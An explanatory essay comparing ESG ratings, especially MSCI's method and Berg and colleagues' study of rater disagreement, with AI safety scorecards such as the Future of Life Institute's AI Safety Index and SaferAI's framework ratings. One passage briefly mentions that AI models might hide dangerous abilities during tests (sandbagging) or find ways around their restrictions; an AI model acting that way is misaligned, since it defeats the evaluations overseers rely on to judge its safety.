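# ESG ratings as a precedent for AI safety scores that diverge from real-world impact

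## What ESG ratings and AI safety scorecards measure

An ESG rating is a score or letter grade for how a company handles environmental, social and governance matters, such as carbon emissions, worker safety and board independence. Financial data firms produce most of these ratings, and investors use them to compare companies. An AI safety scorecard is a published set of safety grades for AI developers. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from new technologies, asks a panel of experts to grade companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind from A+ to F.

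ESG ratings are about forty years older than AI safety scorecards, so researchers have had time to compare thousands of them with one another and with the conduct of the rated companies. Nobody can yet do this on that scale for AI developers, which is why ESG ratings are of interest as a precedent. How good a precedent they are depends on what each kind of grade measures, and the names of the grades don't reliably show that.

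### Where ESG ratings came from

The first ESG rating agency, Eiris, opened in 1983. Kinder, Lydenberg and Domini (KLD) followed in the United States in 1990. Their early customers were a small, specialised group, including faith-based organisations, who wanted to screen companies before buying their shares.

Large financial data firms then bought into ESG raters, and ratings that had served investors with particular scruples became a standard product of mainstream finance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022), a comparison of six raters, lists the purchases. MSCI, which also builds stock market indexes, bought KLD in 2010. Morningstar bought 40 percent of Sustainalytics in 2017. In 2019, Moody's bought Vigeo-Eiris and S&P Global bought RobecoSAM.

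The customers changed accordingly. On its *ESG Ratings* page, MSCI lists pension funds, sovereign wealth funds, endowments and asset managers as users, and says it covers more than 17,000 issuers of securities. Berg and colleagues report that by 2020, 3,038 investors with over $100 trillion in combined assets had signed a commitment to take ESG information into account. Signing doesn't show how much weight an investor gives to a rating, so the figure is better evidence of reach than of influence. The International Capital Market Association, a trade body, surveyed its investor members in October 2025 for *The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products* (2026). The respondents managed an estimated $28 trillion between them. Academics also use the ratings as a ready-made measure of corporate conduct, and MSCI rates investment funds by taking a weighted average of the ratings of each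 fund's holdings.

Berg and colleagues distinguish ESG ratings from credit ratings. A credit rating concerns the probability that a borrower will default, which is an event anyone can later check. ESG performance has no agreed definition, so part of what an ESG rater sells, in their view, is an interpretation of the term.

### How MSCI builds a rating

MSCI publishes enough about its method for an outsider to trace a rating from the initial data to the final letter grade. The data is public and comes from government and NGO datasets and from documents that companies release. A 2017 MSCI leaflet advertises that MSCI uses no questionnaires.

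MSCI uses this material to score indicators, the smallest units of the rating. In an illustration that MSCI published in May 2025, the indicator for the scope of a company's information security certifications has a score of 10.0 and, apparently, a weight of 7.5 percent. The indicators add up to a score for the company's practices, which is 9.0 in the illustration. MSCI then seems to subtract 1.3 points for controversies, which leaves 7.7. MSCI uses "controversy" to mean a case in which someone alleges that the company harmed society or the environment.

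The next level up consists of what MSCI calls key issues, each scored from 0 to 10. Carbon emissions would be a key issue for an electricity company. The score reflects how much the issue could cost a company in that industry and how well the company manages it. Where it applies, MSCI also gives credit for products that help the environment or society (*ESG Ratings Methodology*, 2024). The key issues and their weights differ by industry. MSCI resets both every year, according to its *ESG Industry Materiality Map*. Each key issue typically makes up 5 to 30 percent of the total, according to MSCI's methodology summary (2020).

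An invented electricity company shows how the parts combine.

| Key issue | Score (0–10) | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions | 4.0 | 30% | 1.2 |
| Water use | 6.0 | 20% | 1.2 |
| Worker safety | 7.0 | 20% | 1.4 |
| Governance | 8.0 | 30% | 2.4 |
| Weighted average | | 100% | 6.2 |

In a weighted average, good governance can make up for a weak record on carbon. ESG ratings work roughly this way. When Berg and colleagues reconstructed six agencies' ratings from category scores using simple linear formulas, their accuracy ranged from 79 to 99 percent.

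But 6.2 is not yet the rating. MSCI adjusts the weighted average against the company's industry peers, which produces a new score from 0 to 10, and translates the result into one of seven letters from AAA down to CCC; the news outlet Reccessary sets out the sequence in plain terms. Suppose, to simplify, that the adjustment just stretches the range of scores within an industry until it fills the whole scale:

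adjusted score = 10 × (company − lowest peer) / (highest peer − lowest peer)

If electricity companies score between 3.0 and 6.5, the invented company's 6.2 becomes 9.1. If the seven letter ratings divide the scale evenly, that is a AAA. Among software firms that score between 6.0 and 9.0, the same 6.2 becomes 0.7, which is a CCC.

MSCI's letter ratings rank companies within an industry, so a power company can earn a top letter while emitting far more carbon than a software firm with a bottom one. MSCI also sets some absolute conditions for its highest rating. Under the definitions in MSCI (2026), a company rated AAA must meet a minimum standard of corporate governance and can't be directly involved in an ongoing controversy of the most severe grade. Morningstar Sustainalytics' *ESG Risk Ratings* instead sort companies into five levels of risk on what the firm describes as an absolute scale.

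MSCI keeps changing the details of its method. The core methodology that took effect in April 2024 ended on 23 March 2026, according to MSCI's archive of past documents. For its successor, MSCI (2025) planned to treat sustainability targets more uniformly and to reduce the effect of controversies that are over or that involve the company only indirectly. Controversies are the part of the rating closest to a record of harm, so the second change, if MSCI made it as proposed, would slightly weaken the link between the letter rating and past events. The definitions from March 2026 still describe a rating relative to industry peers, with the same emphasis on risk and how companies manage it.

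### Financial and impact materiality

Raters call an issue "material" if it is important enough to count. Under financial materiality, an issue counts if it affects the company's finances, regardless of its effect on others, while under impact materiality it counts if the company affects people or the environment through it.

MSCI's website says its ratings are designed to measure "resilience to financially relevant, industry-specific sustainability risks and opportunities". MSCI defines a risk as financially relevant if it may lead to losses for the company, so the ratings consider harm to outsiders through its possible cost to the company. To choose issues for an industry, MSCI starts with the negative externalities that companies in it generate, or the costs they impose on others, and asks which of these may become unexpected costs for the companies themselves in the medium to long term.

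Two factories that release the same waste into similar rivers do equal harm, so they rate the same on impact materiality. But if one is in a country that fines polluters heavily and the other is in a country that has never fined any, the first has a problem by the standard of financial materiality and the second may not. A rater that takes the long view will allow for the chance that the second country passes a law or that people downstream sue. The two standards overlap to the extent that companies end up paying for the harm they do, and the size of that overlap in practice is an empirical question.

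MSCI doesn't offer its ESG rating as a measure of pollution, so the familiar complaint that a heavy polluter can hold an AAA is less damning than it sounds. Investors who want to know about harm can buy other MSCI products. In these, MSCI grades controversies by the nature and scale of the alleged harm to society or the environment, assesses companies against the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and provides greenhouse gas data.

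The reply is less convincing because the marketing has not always matched it. An older version of MSCI's *ESG Ratings* page put its statement about financially relevant risks under the slogan "Powering better investment decisions for a better world". A reader could understandably have concluded that a high rating meant a better world.

AI safety scorecards don't have this ambiguity. The Future of Life Institute describes its index as an assessment of how responsibly companies develop and deploy advanced systems, and it gives no weight to whether irresponsible conduct would cost them money. That is much closer to impact materiality. Anthropic, whose shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, may soon be assessed both ways. An ESG rater applying MSCI's standard would assess how a safety failure could affect the company,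 while the institute's reviewers consider how it could affect everyone else.

### From disclosure to net effect

Even raters who try to assess harm rarely observe it directly, and most of what they can observe is only indirectly related to it.

The invented electricity company illustrates the steps. Its published report on its emissions and its plans for them is disclosure. Its board's target of halving emissions by 2035 is a policy. Shutting down a coal-fired unit and building a wind farm is an implemented practice. The tonnes of carbon dioxide its chimneys emit the following year are an outcome. The net effect is the difference between the world with the company in it and the world without it, including the company's effect on rivals. If the company had sold the coal unit to a buyer who kept it running, instead of shutting it down, its own emissions would have fallen by just as much, but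 total emissions would not have fallen.

Each step can fail to lead to the next. Companies can publish a great deal without deciding anything, adopt targets and then miss them, or install equipment that works badly. Conversely, a firm that publishes nothing may pollute very little. A practice score is built mainly from what a company discloses, promises and does internally, and the case for using one depends on each step usually leading to the next. An outcome measure records what happened in the world, such as tonnes emitted, laws broken or people harmed.

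Suppose an AI developer's new model might help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The developer's disclosure is the system card it publishes, which describes the model's abilities and the tests it went through. The developer also has a safety framework, a published policy for identifying and managing severe risks from its models, in which it promises that no such model will go on sale without safeguards. The practice is whether staff run the tests in time and switch the safeguards on. Timing is a real weakness here. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The outcome is whether anyone gets dangerous help from the model and whether people come to harm.

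The net effect of a developer's decision to release a model or hold it back depends heavily on what other developers do. If the developer holds the model back, customers may turn to a rival with weaker safeguards, and the world gains little. If it releases the model, rivals may rush out their own, or they may copy its safeguards, in which case the developer has done more good than its own record would suggest. Companies consider one another when they write their policies. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause, and that some cited competitors' behaviour as a condition.

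The emissions case and the AI case differ at the fourth step. A power station's daily emissions can be metered, but the AI harms that safety researchers worry about most are catastrophes that have not happened, so there is nothing yet to measure. A rater of AI developers therefore has to rely more heavily on practices than an ESG rater does, at least for the gravest risks.

### How the AI Safety Index works

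The Future of Life Institute published its first index in November 2024 and its fourth, the Summer 2026 edition, in July 2026. In early December 2026, its home page still listed the Summer edition among its recent projects, but no later Winter edition.

The Summer 2026 index covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the French developer Mistral. The institute picked them mainly because their models were highly capable, based on a public leaderboard in April 2026, and it makes sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It assesses them on 37 indicators in six domains.

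| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities; outside testing before release |
| Current Harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks; watermarking; major incidents and the response to them |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Risk identification; risk governance |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities; technical safety research |
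| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure; whistleblowing policy |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Publication of system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model; signing the EU's code of practice |

The evidence runs up to 3 June 2026. Most of it is public: system cards, research papers, policy documents, press reports, and results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The Future of Life Institute also emailed a 35-question survey to the nine companies, five of which answered. Staff sorted the evidence into grading sheets, which the institute publishes, and passed them to seven outside reviewers. The reviewers include Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs Oxford's AI governance initiative.

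Each reviewer gives a company one letter grade for a whole domain, and reviewers grade only the domains that suit their expertise. The institute sets no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer may care mostly about whistleblowing and another about legal structure. The institute then converts the letters into numbers (4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 0 for an F), averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, and averages the six domain scores to get an overall score. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66, the highest in the Summer edition, combines domain scores that range from a D+ on existential safety to a B+ on information sharing.

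The overall score still involves weights, because it is a plain average of six domains. Each domain counts for a sixth, however many indicators it contains. If a reviewer weighted all indicators within a domain equally, each of the four on safety frameworks would count for about 4.2 percent of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing for about 1.7 percent. Outsiders can't tell whether any reviewer does this, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. They therefore couldn't reconstruct these scores the way Berg and colleagues reconstructed ESG ratings, even with all of the evidence.

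The index is easier to interpret than MSCI's letter grades in one respect, because its reviewers apply absolute standards and all nine companies could fail. MSCI grades companies relative to their industry peers, so some company always ranks near the top, even if every company in the industry performs badly.

The reviewers depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Companies seldom publish what they spend on protecting their models from theft, so the institute has no indicator for it and looks instead at how they assess security risks. The institute's description of its Current Harms domain as "demonstrated safety outcomes" can also mislead, because four of the domain's nine indicators are benchmarks. A benchmark result shows how a model behaved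 in a test, which is better evidence than a promise but doesn't record actual harm to people. The indicator for major incidents, new in the Summer 2026 edition, comes closer to recording harm, though it also covers how the company responded.

### SaferAI and two other scorecards

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, rates only the text of published safety frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria. These fall under four headings: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and sets thresholds for action, how it treats them, and who inside the company is responsible. Because the criteria and weights are fixed, the method resembles an ESG rater's formula more than the institute's panel, and a reader can trace a score back to its parts.

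Of the steps from disclosure to net effect, SaferAI's ratings cover nothing beyond policy. A company would score well if it wrote an excellent framework and ignored it. SaferAI would have nothing to rate if a company had no written framework, however careful it was. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute gathered its evidence. An advantage of rating only frameworks is that they are public, so people who disagree about a score can read the same text and don't have to rely on the company's account of its internal practices.

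AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluated what the leading developers were doing to avert catastrophic risks, but it has had no updates since September 2025. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford research centre first published in October 2023, grades developers on how much they disclose about their models and does not grade safety itself.

These scorecards are less independent than they look. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index takes the four indicators in its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI and uses evidence that SaferAI supplied, although the institute's own reviewers do the grading. Its indicator on technical safety research builds on AI Lab Watch's list, adding newer papers and companies that the list left out. Agreement between the AI Safety Index and SaferAI about a developer's framework is therefore weaker evidence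 than agreement between two raters who had each started from scratch.

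## Three views of what the ESG record means for rating AI developers

The history of ESG ratings can be read as a warning to people who grade AI developers, as a defence of their work, or as having little relevance to AI because the industries differ. Nobody seems to have published a full comparison of ESG ratings with AI safety scorecards, so this section partly reconstructs all three views from their best advocates, most of whom were writing about only one kind of rating.

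### ESG assessment applied to AI

Most published work adds AI to ESG assessment. IR Impact's *Why companies and investors need AI performance scorings* (2026), for instance, cites credit ratings and ESG metrics as models for a new set of scores on AI. *Thoughts about Policy Ecosystems* compares voluntary standards for corporate social responsibility with an American risk management framework for AI, and concludes that AI governance lacks the standardised reporting that companies already use for social responsibility. The comparison does not cover ratings.

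The most developed attempt comes from Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, and the investment manager Alphinity. *Integrating ESG and AI* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) describes their toolkit for investors. An investor looks at what a company uses AI for and which environmental and social effects may follow, checks the company against ten governance indicators, and can then examine particular risks in depth.

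The toolkit draws on interviews with 28 companies, which *Achieving Responsible AI Through ESG* (Perera, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports separately. Forty percent of the companies (about eleven) had an internal policy on responsible AI, but only 10 percent (about three) published one. An investor who scored published policies would therefore have missed about eight companies with unpublished ones, regardless of how good those policies were. The real share of companies with a policy is probably lower than 40 percent, because the researchers invited more than 100 companies and those that declined often said their work on responsible AI was immature.

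Perera and colleagues also list a strong ESG record as one source of investor confidence. If investors extend that confidence to how a company handles AI, any flaws in its ESG rating will also affect their judgment of its AI practices.

Most of the 28 companies are users of AI, such as banks, miners and oil producers, rather than developers. ESG investors who look at developers may have different worries from the people who write safety scorecards. Raimonde, in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*, quotes a director at the wealth manager Bailard, which checks an AI company's disclosures for water use, energy demand and data centres in communities that already suffer from pollution. A developer could do well on all three and still release a model that helps someone build a weapon.

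### The warning

Tariq Fancy was BlackRock's chief investment officer for sustainable investing until he quit in 2019. In *The Secret Diary of a ‘Sustainable Investor’*, he calls sustainable investing "a dangerous placebo that harms the public interest". He says in Climate and Capital Media's *‘ESG’ and ‘sustainability investing’ are deadly distractions in the climate crisis* that ESG lets people think they are making progress when they aren't. He told Fortune India, for *Why ESG Is No Alpha Strategy* (2022), that this false sense of progress was delaying government action.

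Fancy argues that part of the problem is that the public and the industry mean different things by ESG. In Chicago Booth's *The Smoke and Mirrors of ESG Investing*, he says most people take it to mean social impact, while some investment managers have persuaded themselves that it means higher returns, ideally with social impact as well. Summa Equity's *Why businesses need to be challenged on their social environmental efforts* reports that he compares ESG to the organisers of a dirty sport advertising good sportsmanship when they should be hiring referees. Fancy found that people who had seen headlines about ESG concluded that they didn't need government regulation. A reply to him on the Oxford Law Blogs (2021) accepts his point about referees and agrees that governments should tax carbon rather than rely on investors' promises.

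Fancy was writing about investment, so his argument needs some adapting to apply to AI scorecards. If reviewers can see little of a company except its documents, a company with good policy writers will get a better grade than an equally careful company without them. Journalists and customers then take the grade as a measure of safety, and legislators begin to think that voluntary effort is working. Even if nobody lies, the company ends up with a reputation for low harm, which it can cite when someone proposes binding rules.

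The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index contains an example of how a company's conduct can differ from its written policy. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's whistleblowing policy is reasonable, but Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The reviewers could take this into account because people outside Meta knew about it. They would have had much less evidence if Meta had discouraged its critics quietly.

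A grade for a company's practices can also turn into a claim that the company is safe when other people repeat it. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, introduces Anthropic as the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts. The experts had given Anthropic a C+ for its practices, the best of nine mediocre grades. The article is about a reported but unproven link between Anthropic's technology and a missile strike on a school in Iran, so Krishan wasn't describing the company this way to do it a favour.

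Some critics think Anthropic trades on this sort of reputation. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) covers an open letter that the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, released the day before Anthropic's planned stock market debut. The signatories, who include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the economist Oliver Hart, accuse Anthropic of using its safety image to attract investors, staff and the public while it weakens its commitments and supports regulation that would benefit it. At least one signatory has a competing interest, having co-founded the rival developer xAI. The accusation, as Exame reports it, concerns Anthropic's image in general, so blaming scorecards for that image would require a further argument.

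The part of the warning about binding rules fits the AI Safety Index least well. One indicator covers how companies engage with proposed safety regulation, so a developer that lobbies against binding rules should lose marks for it. The institute also criticises Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI because their leaders' reassuring messages don't match the companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation. The institute is clearly not telling the public that voluntary effort is enough, although people who see only the letter grades won't know that.

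### The defence

Defenders of ESG ratings can accept much of this criticism, and some of them helped write it. *The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) shares three of its four authors with *Aggregate Confusion*, the study that documented how much ESG raters disagree. It gives the example of a regulator who judges companies by the share of managers from historically disadvantaged groups. A company could "hit the target, but miss the point" by reaching the right share while still mistreating people from those groups.

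Berg and colleagues still think that abandoning the ratings would be a mistake, because the things that matter most are often hard to measure, and people who measure only what is convenient will neglect the rest. They propose measuring the important things anyway and letting the precision of each measurement determine how it is used. They also don't think that disagreement among raters makes rating futile. They estimate that more than 60 percent of an ESG score is noise, but they find that the raters' scores share a common component. However, they test that component against stock returns, so it doesn't follow that companies with high scores do less harm.

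They write that the shortcomings "call for redesign". They want regulators to standardise what companies disclose but not the ratings themselves, so that raters would disagree only about how to interpret the facts. A standardised rating would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate.

They also worry about simple averages, because a company could treat LGBTQ+ people better and women worse and keep the same score. They expect most people to find that unacceptable. The AI Safety Index has the same weakness, since a developer could gain a full letter grade on information sharing, lose one on existential safety, and keep the same overall score.

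Other writers go further and see disagreement between raters as partly a good sign. A commentary from the London School of Economics attributes it to raters measuring different things for different users. *The Market for ESG Ratings*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, more cautiously suggests that disagreement over which issues to include may reflect useful specialisation, but that raters also disagree because their data or methods differ or because measurement is noisy. By that reasoning, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute could rank developers differently without either being wrong, because they grade different things.

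SaferAI makes the most direct case for AI scorecards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists four benefits of rigorous public assessment, none of which is measuring harm.

- It shows what is feasible. Anthropic scored 75 percent for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median among twelve companies was zero. Its rivals would have trouble claiming that such a post is impractical.
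- It may push companies to improve for the sake of their reputation, particularly if they depend on it to hire people or to deal with regulators.
- It tells each company where its gaps are. SaferAI gives its reasoning and a suggested improvement for all 780 combinations of company and criterion.
- It informs other people. Regulators can look for gaps in the law, investors can assess their exposure to AI risks, and campaigners can use the findings to demand new rules.

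Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the gap between written commitments and actual practice, and say they check whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. They also think the current frameworks are more useful for companies' internal work than for outside accountability, because the wording is often too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept its promises.

That last finding is a good argument for grading documents, at least where they have legal force. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation. A company that makes no specific promises in its framework has little to violate, and someone has to read the framework closely to notice that they are missing.

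Zach Stein-Perlman defends his AI Lab Watch scores more modestly. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he says he doesn't "feel great about the numbers" and sees the scorecard mainly as a collection of information. One reader called it silly to turn guesswork into a score and asked what 37 percent would mean. Stein-Perlman thinks the numbers are much better than nothing and than any existing substitute. He may well be right, but that doesn't explain what a score of 37 percent means.

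The defence is hard to reconcile with using grades to create reputational pressure. In a summary of its index, the Future of Life Institute (2026) says it wants to create such pressure to counter competition, which may reward profit over safety. But companies will care about their grades mainly if customers, recruits and officials think the grades are informative about safety. If everyone read a C+ as a careful description of policies and procedures, fewer people would be impressed or alarmed by it. The defenders therefore need the public to treat the grades as a sign of safety, which also makes the warning plausible.

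### The case that AI is too different

The third view is the most heavily reconstructed. Much of its material comes from Stelling and colleagues, who explain how advanced AI differs from older high-risk industries but don't use those differences to reject the ESG comparison.

Those industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents. With advanced AI, some harms could be irreversible or global, which would leave no chance to learn. Models may also gain dangerous abilities before developers have adequate safeguards. The models might hide those abilities during tests, which researchers call sandbagging, or find ways around their restrictions. Developers who expect AI to transform the economy also have a strong reason to put speed before safety.

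AI scorecards also differ from ESG ratings in that they cover far fewer companies and come mainly from nonprofits. On this view, findings about thousands of ordinary companies can't reveal much about a handful of AI developers.

Most of these differences could make AI scores either more or less trustworthy than ESG ratings. For example, no catastrophe has occurred so far, and a flawed scoring method can survive for years if no event contradicts it, which is a reason to trust the scores less. But the lack of catastrophes also gives raters of catastrophic risk a better reason to grade practices than ESG raters have, since ESG raters could often use emissions data, though this doesn't make the grades accurate.

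The small number of companies lets seven reviewers look at each one closely, which would be impossible with the 17,000 issuers MSCI covers. It also makes the results very hard to test. With nine companies, the correlation between a score and a measure of harm has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, compared with about 0.07 for 900 companies.

Even nine companies may be too varied for one set of standards. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* relates that Mistral, after coming last, told AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models. Mistral releases models that users can download and modify. The objection serves its interests, and it hadn't answered the institute's survey, but the objection has some merit because a developer can't easily monitor or withdraw a model running on other people's computers.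 Whether this should excuse Mistral or count against it depends on whether the index grades effort or danger.

Nonprofit ownership is just as ambiguous. Breakthrough Institute's *Is ESG the Future or A Replay of the 2008 Financial Crisis?* describes ESG raters that also advise companies on presenting themselves as green. A nonprofit that sells nothing to the companies it grades has less reason to flatter them, but it may have causes of its own. The Future of Life Institute's indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence.

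The speed of AI development is harder to see as an advantage for AI ratings. The institute publishes its index about twice a year, and a developer can release a far more capable model between editions. A power company's plants change much less in that time.

These differences are a good reason not to apply figures from ESG research to AI developers, but a weaker reason to ignore the incentives behind those figures. An AI developer, like any other company, has a reason to write a better document if doing so can raise its grade and it gains from a higher grade.

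### The questions that divide the three views

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions of fact, on some of which ESG research has far more evidence than AI research.

1. Why do raters disagree about the same company? If they have chosen to measure different things, users can pick the rating that suits them. If they are trying to measure the same thing and get different results, at least one of them has it wrong.
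2. Do the scores track harm? The warning loses much of its force if companies with high scores really do pollute less, break fewer laws and hurt fewer people.
3. Do companies respond to ratings with better conduct or with better paperwork? The defence depends most on this, because a poor measure of harm could still push companies to improve.
4. Can a company's practices indicate its net effect? A developer might handle its own models carefully and still drive its rivals to move faster.
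5. Would independent raters cure the faults? They would if the faults of ESG ratings come from who pays for them. If the faults come from grading documents, a nonprofit that grades documents will have them too.

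## Why raters disagree about the same company

ESG raters often give the same company very different scores. *Aggregate Confusion*, by Berg and colleagues, is a thorough attempt to find out how much of the disagreement comes from raters measuring different things and how much from their using different methods to measure the same thing.

### How far apart ESG raters are

The six raters are KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. Berg and colleagues mainly use ratings from 2014, when all six covered the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of raters range from 0.38 to 0.71 and average 0.54. A correlation of 1 would mean that two raters' scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that they have no linear relationship. Credit ratings agree much more closely, with a correlation of 0.99, though Berg and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration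 because they had to turn letter grades into numbers to calculate it.

Some companies that score 1.5 standard deviations above average with Sustainalytics, which puts them in its top tenth, score below average with other raters. Of the six raters, Sustainalytics agrees most with the others, so raters typically disagree more than this example shows.

Berg and colleagues also calculate Krippendorff's alpha, which expresses the agreement of any number of raters in one figure:

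alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The six raters' agreement score is 0.55. Researchers conventionally look for at least 0.8 and treat 0.667 as the minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions from a set of ratings.

Raters agree least on governance, where the average correlation between their scores is 0.30, compared with 0.42 for social scores and 0.53 for environmental scores. The low governance figure is surprising, because much of governance concerns boards, pay and audits, which companies have to document. Agreement also tends to fall as the subject gets narrower, apparently because some disagreements cancel out when raters add up the parts. For instance, the average correlations for water and energy are 0.36 and 0.38, well below the figure for environmental scores as a whole.

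### Splitting a gap into scope, measurement and weight

Each rater breaks ESG down differently. Refinitiv has 282 indicators, for example, and Moody's ESG has 38. To make the ratings comparable before explaining the gaps, Berg and colleagues listed the six raters' 709 indicators and sorted them into 64 categories, creating a category whenever at least two raters had an indicator for the same attribute. Only ten categories, including water, labour practices and product safety, have indicators from all six raters, and three raters have no indicator for taxes.

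They then averaged each rater's indicators within a category to get a category score, and used regression to estimate the weight each rater gives each category. They used these scores and weights to split the gap between any two ratings into three parts.

- **Scope divergence** comes from categories that only one of the two raters covers.
- **Measurement divergence** comes from different scores in a category that both cover.
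- **Weight divergence** comes from giving the same category a different importance.

For raters A and B, the gap in their ratings of one company is:

gap = scope + measurement + weight

scope = sum of (A's score × A's weight) over categories only A covers − sum of (B's score × B's weight) over categories only B covers

measurement = sum of (A's score − B's score) × common weight, over categories both cover

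weight = sum of [A's score × (A's weight − common weight) − B's score × (B's weight − common weight)], over the same categories

Berg and colleagues estimate the common weights by fitting a single set to both ratings at once. They use these weights for the measurement part, so differences there can come only from the scores.

Suppose two raters assess a company on water, lobbying and taxes. A score of 0 is average, and 1 is one standard deviation better.

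| Category | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Lobbying | 1.0 | 0.2 | not covered | |
| Taxes | not covered | | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| **Rating** | **1.0** | | **−0.2** | |

The gap between the two ratings is 1.2. Lobbying adds 0.2 to A's rating and taxes take 0.2 off B's, so scope accounts for 0.4. Both raters cover water, and the midpoint of their weights is 0.7. Measurement accounts for the difference in their water scores times that midpoint, or (1.0 − 0.0) × 0.7 = 0.7. Weight accounts for the remaining 0.1, which is A's score of 1.0 times the 0.1 by which A's weight exceeds the midpoint. B's score is zero, so B's weight adds nothing. Scope makes up 33% of the gap, measurement 58% and weight 8%.

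Berg and colleagues calculate how much each part contributes to the variance of the gap between two raters' scores across all 924 companies. On average over the fifteen pairs of raters, measurement contributes 56 percent, scope 38 percent and weight 6 percent.

Investors who applied their own weights to the raters' data would remove very little of the disagreement, because the raters already differ in what they include and how they score it. The estimated weights also differ a lot, though this matters less. The three most important categories for KLD are climate risk management, product safety and pay, while for Moody's ESG they are diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. Surprisingly, the regressions give environmental fines a weight of zero for each of the three raters that record them. This doesn't prove that the raters ignore fines, since related categories may pick up the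 effect.

MSCI differs from the average. Scope contributes 68 percent of its disagreement with other raters, because MSCI scores how relevant each issue is to a particular company as well as how the company manages it. None of the other five raters has indicators for relevance. MSCI owns KLD, and the two ratings probably draw on very similar data, which leaves them less room to disagree about the facts. Measurement contributes only 17 percent of the gap between them, compared with 79 percent for Moody's ESG and Refinitiv.

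### Differences of definition and plain errors

The 56 percent of disagreement attributed to measurement includes cases where neither rater has made a mistake. In an example from Berg and colleagues, one rater judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of labour cases brought against the company. Both can have accurate figures and still disagree. Their disagreement counts as measurement because both are rating "labour practices", but one could just as well say that they measure two different things.

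How much of the disagreement is attributed to scope, measurement or weight depends on how broad the categories are. If Berg and colleagues had matched only identical indicators, the raters would have had nothing in common and scope would have explained all of the disagreement. With 26 broader categories from an accounting standards body, measurement's share rises to 60 percent. An alternative method based on regression makes scope as important as measurement. In 2017 data without KLD, measurement is again the largest source. The small role of weight is more consistent across these variations than the exact split between scope and measurement.

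Categories that leave little to interpret provide better evidence of error. Sustainalytics and Refinitiv both record whether a company's chair and chief executive are separate people. If both raters were right about every company, their correlation would be 1, but it is 0.59. Their correlation is 0.92 for membership of the UN Global Compact, a public list of companies that have endorsed certain principles. The raters may have collected their data at different times, or disagreed about how to classify a former chief executive who stays on as chair. Even so, an investor would want to check a rater's claim that a company has an independent chair.

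On some issues, raters come to opposite conclusions. Lobbying scores from Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG are negatively correlated, so a company that does well with one tends to do badly with the other. The same is true of Sustainalytics' and Refinitiv's scores on indigenous rights.

Raters therefore disagree partly because they make different choices, as users can reasonably want them to, and partly because they fail to establish what companies do. Berg and colleagues are right to worry more about the second cause, but their figures don't show how much of the disagreement it explains.

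### The rater effect

Berg and colleagues find that some measurement differences follow a pattern. A rater that scores a company high in one category tends to score it high in others, which they call the rater effect and psychologists call the halo effect. Averaging several raters would remove most random differences, but it may not remove these.

"Aggregate Confusion" measures how much a rater's overall view of a company affects its category scores by pooling all the companies' scores in the categories that all six raters cover. Differences between companies explain 22 percent of the variation in these scores. Allowing for each rater's tendency to score a particular company higher or lower across all categories raises the figure to 38 percent. A stricter version first accounts for each company's strengths and weaknesses in particular categories, which explain 47 percent of the variation.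 Adding the raters' overall views of each company raises that to 62 percent. In both versions, a rater's overall view of a company explains about 15 percent of the variation in category scores.

A rater can give a company high or low scores across many subjects without its analysts being biased. One explanation is that raters assign each analyst a set of companies rather than subjects, so a good impression of a company's water use carries over to its labour practices. S&P Global suggested another to Berg and colleagues. Some raters won't give a company a good score on an indicator if the company leaves the corresponding question on their questionnaire blank, whatever it actually does. A company that ignores the questionnaire therefore gets low scores on every indicator.

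The rater effect also means that the detail in a rating can be partly redundant. For S&P Global, a tenth of the categories are enough to explain 75 percent of the overall rating. Readers may mistake sixty scores for sixty separate pieces of evidence, even though the rater's general opinion of the company has influenced many of them.

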